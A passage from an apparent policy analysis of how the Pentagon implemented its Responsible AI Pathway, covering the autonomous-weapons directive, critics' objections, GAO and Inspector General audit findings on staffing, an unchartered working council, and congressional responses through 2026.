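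The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or autonomous systems that aren't weapons. The last exclusion may be the most important for AI, because it could exempt software that recommends targets to an officer, who then orders a strike with another weapon. Such software might influence more attacks than any single autonomous drone. To govern it, the Pentagon would have to rely on the principles, the Pathway and the purchasing rules that Lugo and Davis found incomplete.

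The 2023 version of the directive appears to be still in force, as Hegseth's January 2026 strategy did not withdraw it. In July, when there was no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" meant, Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for updating the Pentagon's existing definitions. Hegseth also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). By 2 December officials had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The directive covers all combatant commands, so it would apply to the new one unless Hegseth changes it.

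### The objections to the directive

Civil-society groups aimed their best-known objections at the directive, not the Pathway. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, accepted that the directive's phrase about human judgment refers to something essential for complying with the law of war. But it complained that the Pentagon had repeated the phrase from 2012 without clarifying it.

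The phrase is ambiguous enough that two commanders could act very differently and both claim to comply. One might think it appropriate to approve every target, while another might approve a type of target, a stretch of desert and a two-hour period, and leave the rest to the weapon. A ship under missile attack has no time for individual approvals, which is a good argument against one fixed rule for all weapons. But the Pentagon could still have described what is appropriate for a few common cases.

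The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* made the same complaint and also criticized the directive's scope. The directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. The United States also has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons for policing or border control. The Pathway has the same limit, but only the president or Congress could have closed this gap, because Hicks had no authority over the CIA.

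Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that most existing frameworks for military AI offer broad principles, such as human oversight, without concrete mechanisms or measures. They would apply stricter oversight to any system that depends on modern AI, with its particular risks, and has some autonomy in helping to decide, or advising, on lethal force, whether or not a human supervises it. This would cover the target-recommending software that may fall outside the directive, but also a great many other systems, each of which would need reviewers.

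A Pentagon official called the 2023 revision of the 2012 directive "a clarification, not a major change" in a Department of Defense account, and said that leaders still considered the directive fundamentally sound. Advocates and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense liked the revision for much the same reason. It had grown from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart showing which weapons need senior review and a working group to guide officials through the process, but it imposed no major new limits on development. Supporters and critics therefore largely agreed about what the revision did, but disagreed about whether the United States needed tighter limits.

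### Ethics inside the existing reviews

Allen had replied to part of this criticism in 2022, when he discussed line 1.4.1 with DefenseScoop. He pointed out that the Pentagon already conducts legal reviews of weapons and has safety standards that apply with or without AI. He wanted the department to build Responsible AI "into — not on top of" these processes instead of creating a separate ethics review. Other experts who spoke to reporters generally agreed that tying the Pathway's tasks to existing directives would provide some accountability.

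Allen's argument is strong because program managers already have to pass the existing reviews, while a new ethics board would have to compete for staff and attention and would give every project another review to wait for. Lugo and Davis's findings also support Allen. They found the oversight guidance weak because it isn't part of the documents and reviews that programs must complete, and they proposed adding it there.

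His approach depends on existing reviews being able to handle AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that current certification procedures grew out of conventional weapons and offer little clarity on AI-specific measures. A lawyer can decide whether a missile is lawful without knowing how engineers labeled training images, but may need to know this to judge whether an AI system will distinguish soldiers from civilians. The principles were also meant to go beyond the law, and legal reviewers could easily treat whatever they add as optional.

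The Pentagon used Allen's approach for autonomous weapons when it wrote the principles into Directive 3000.09, which lets senior officials stop a program. As of November 2025, it had not written them into its core purchasing rules for software that recommends targets.

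## Whether it was staffed, funded and carried out

The Pathway left the components to find the money and people for their own lines of effort. This has some merit, since the Army knows better than a central office which of its programs can spare an engineer, but it means Responsible AI competes with everything else a component wants to buy. A general choosing between software testers and more drones will see the benefit of the drones sooner, and the Pathway does not appear to penalize that choice.

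In March 2022, three months before the Pathway came out, GAO had found that the department's AI strategies did not fully describe the resources they needed. Two of the experts who commented in June also foresaw shortages. Sisson pointed to siloed data and missing infrastructure, and Spirk told DefenseScoop that talent was scarce. A single component can do little about either problem, because a Marine Corps official can't open an Air Force database, and the services compete for engineers with each other and with technology companies.

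Later audits supported Spirk's warning. In December 2023, GAO (2023) reported that the department couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions required AI skills, so its components had to look for experts without a complete record of them. The Inspector General's office (DoD OIG) reported that in 2024 the CDAO and the department's Chief Information Officer were still developing a database to account for AI spending. Without one, it would be hard to work out how much the Pentagon spent on AI overall, let alone on Responsible AI.

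### What the Pentagon delivered

The Pentagon completed a good part of the plan. The components named their Responsible AI leads early on, and in 2023 the CDAO released the Responsible AI Toolkit, which guides project teams in finding and correcting departures from good practice. DoD says it updates the toolkit regularly. DoD also co-chaired a White House working group that set out to adapt the toolkit for other federal agencies.

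The toolkit is voluntary, so an office that is behind schedule can skip it. A Marine Corps respondent told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). This is a serious gap because much of the military's intelligence and targeting work is classified.

In April 2026, nearly four years after Hicks signed the plan, the CDAO's own records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as incomplete. The other 35 make up about 55 percent. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with the targets in a Pentagon management plan: 56 percent by the end of fiscal year 2024, 76 percent by the end of fiscal year 2025 and 84 percent by the end of fiscal year 2026. Those percentages equal about 36, 49 and 54 lines of effort. If the Pentagon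 counted completion the same way in both documents, it was still one short of its September 2024 target in April 2026, and would have had to finish 19 more in about six months to meet the last target.

These percentages weight every task equally, so naming an official counts as much as building a set of tests, and the 29 unfinished tasks could be the hardest ones or minor paperwork. More seriously, GAO found, and Bureaucracy Times also reports, that the CDAO tracked the tasks but had no measures of whether Responsible AI was being put into practice. Such measures might include the share of fielded systems that had gone through the toolkit, or the number of faults that testers caught before fielding.

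### The office and its council

The fullest account of how the Pentagon carried out the plan is GAO's review, published on 14 October 2026. A Senate committee had requested the review in its report on the fiscal year 2025 defense authorization bill. GAO's auditors worked on it for about two years, starting in September 2024.

The Pathway called for the CDAO to staff its Responsible AI office fully. In 2023 a memo authorized ten positions, including an AI ethicist, for what is now the Responsible AI Division. By February 2026 the CDAO had filled three of them. GAO did not say which seven were empty, so it is unclear whether the ethicist position was filled. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff while the office was restructuring.

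The officials said the division's task was to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and to reduce policy barriers. That is a lot for three people in a department with 378 reported uses of AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that, according to CDAO officials, the true number is probably higher. The components handle most of the work on individual systems, so the three don't have to check them all, but they can't give much help to any one project.

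The vacancies may overstate the shortage somewhat, because two other branches of the CDAO also work on Responsible AI. The Policy Branch compares uses of AI with existing policy to find gaps and safety problems, and the Capabilities and Development Branch is supposed to collect lessons from across the department. But officials described much of this as planned work, and GAO still concluded that the CDAO had to address its Responsible AI workforce needs.

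The Responsible AI Working Council was meant to be the forum where components raised shared problems. The Pathway called for the council to have a charter, but GAO found that it had none. CDAO officials acknowledged that the council had not met from late 2024 until August 2025. They blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risk. Both projects were closely related to the council's subject. The office might have managed them and held the meetings too if more of its ten positions had been filled.

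Officials from four components told GAO that during the months of the council's lapse they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work under the Pathway. The Air Force was building its own system of AI oversight and struggled to find out what other components were doing, which was the kind of question the council existed to answer.

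The council has met again since August 2025, but it still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. A lack of money can't explain the missing charter, which would be only a few pages long. A charter wouldn't guarantee useful meetings, but a component could cite it if the CDAO didn't hold a meeting on schedule.

### Ten AI projects

GAO also surveyed ten components between 12 June and 14 August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. The ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

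Components did fairly well on governance, where every one had taken at least one step. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. But an oversight body can exist in guidance and still do little. The Working Council, for example, stopped meeting.

Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. This is the survey result that counts most directly against the Pathway, because requirements validation is one of its six tenets. Contractors build what the requirements specify, and adding a feature later usually costs more. But the respondents may have overlooked requirements that did match. A requirement for accuracy in bad weather, for example, serves the "reliable" principle even if nobody has labeled it Responsible AI. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also said that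 some of the projects were at an early stage, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

Seven respondents said that someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. Not knowing is excusable early in a project but becomes a problem if it lasts until fielding.

Six respondents said that their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said theirs had not. Unless their projects were too new for anyone to have looked, I would worry more about the four, because almost any military AI system carries some operational risk that a careful office will find.

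Bot Mutiny reports that an Air Force respondent said companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. This makes the "traceable" principle hard to meet, because Air Force engineers can't audit information that suppliers won't disclose. Adding staff would not solve this problem, because the Pentagon would have to negotiate for access in its contracts.

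GAO warned against generalizing from these ten projects to the whole department. It did not choose them at random, and even in a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. The components also reported on their own projects, and one project is a poor guide to an organization the size of the Army. Almost all the answers came from the months when the council was not meeting, and all of them predate Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, although GAO updated its project summaries through March 2026. The survey also did not test whether projects that followed the tenets worked better than those that didn't.

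Ten cases are still enough to show that, three years after the Pathway came out, at least some project offices could not connect any of their requirements to it. Officials told GAO that access to more expertise on the guidelines would help them, which makes the seven empty positions harder to justify.

### The Pentagon's reply and the CDAO's lower rank

GAO recommended that the CDAO issue a charter for the council and address the workforce needs of the Responsible AI Division. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October. NPR asked the Pentagon when it would act and got no reply. Eight days is too short a time to judge the Pentagon by. But the agreement is hard to reconcile with the officials' statement that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies, unless the CDAO plans to borrow staff from elsewhere or train people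 it already has.

Czyz told NPR that one reason for the uneven results is that the tenets come from a memo, which is weaker than a department instruction, though the department had signaled that its staff should follow them. Officials with too few staff will tend to deal with their binding obligations first.

The CDAO's move down the hierarchy in August 2025 may have made matters worse. Before then, GAO says, the CDAO reported to the Secretary of Defense through the deputy secretary. Hicks was deputy secretary when she signed the Pathway, so the person who had ordered the work could also hold the other offices accountable for it. The CDAO now has to go through the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering first. This is a disadvantage in a dispute with the Army or the Navy, whose secretaries answer directly to the Secretary of Defense.

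The council stopped meeting in late 2024, months before the reorganization and before Hegseth took office, so the move can't explain all of the neglect, which began under the administration that wrote the Pathway. The vacancies are harder to date. The CDAO had three people in the division in February 2026, but it is unclear from that figure whether it had ever filled the other seven positions or had lost people during the restructuring.

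In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Existing programs were to continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name gives the office no new powers. Its website now lists only two officials, its head Cameron Stanley and his principal deputy. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that several other senior roles were empty, according to an anonymous source. The Pentagon would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, its main AI platform for command and intelligence. Commanders and members of Congress can't easily hold anyone accountable for a program if they can't find out who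 runs it.

### Earlier audits

The Inspector General's November 2024 evaluation also found delays in the CDAO's policies in general. The CDAO's charter was due on 1 June 2022, three weeks before the Pathway came out, but it was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed the coordination it required across the department and a staff shortage in the office that publishes policy. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four organizations that had merged into the CDAO, and the new drafts would have dealt with only six of those documents. The CDAO and the Chief Information Officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and so about which of them was responsible for it.

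In its reply, the CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. It argued that it already had guidance for carrying out the department's 2023 AI strategy. It blamed uneven progress on the Pentagon's "organizationally siloed structure", which is close to what Sisson had said in 2022. The inspectors refused to include that explanation in their report because they had no evidence for it. It is still plausible, because an office that can only coordinate will struggle when its partners don't share their data and plans.

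In April 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* recommended that the Pentagon and three other agencies collect lessons from past AI purchases and apply them to new ones. The components' one-year reports under the Pathway had much the same purpose. GAO would have had less reason to make this recommendation if the Pentagon had produced such reports regularly.

After GAO's March 2022 audit, the Pentagon included the principles of GAO's AI accountability framework in its 2023 strategy, and GAO accepted that this met one of its recommendations. But earlier recommendations on collaboration and the AI workforce were still open in May 2026.

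### Faster adoption, and what Congress has done

The need for reviewers has meanwhile grown. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that on the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran, Central Command used Claude, running on Maven, to produce and rank about 1,000 targets. On 1 May the Pentagon went from one authorized supplier of frontier AI on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff, testing infrastructure or legal capacity. They think the Pentagon was right to remove many of its old barriers to speed, but they object that it has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. The Pathway had named the offices that would do its work. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry note that it named no office to do the work and directed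 no money to it.

Congress has more power than any auditor over whether the Pathway is carried out, because it writes the Pentagon's budget and can turn a recommendation into law. So far it has mostly asked for information and set up new bodies. GAO did its review at the Senate committee's request, and the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires a cross-functional team to assess and oversee AI models. That team is safer than one created by policy, because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can't waive a statute, but it can't do much without staff.

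GAO has suggested that Congress consider directing the Pentagon to carry out the older recommendations on collaboration and the workforce. Congress has had only a few weeks to respond. Such a directive would require the Pentagon to identify its AI experts, which it must do before it can assign them to Responsible AI. The directive alone would not fill the seven positions. To fill them, Congress would probably have to set aside money or require the CDAO to report regularly on its hiring.
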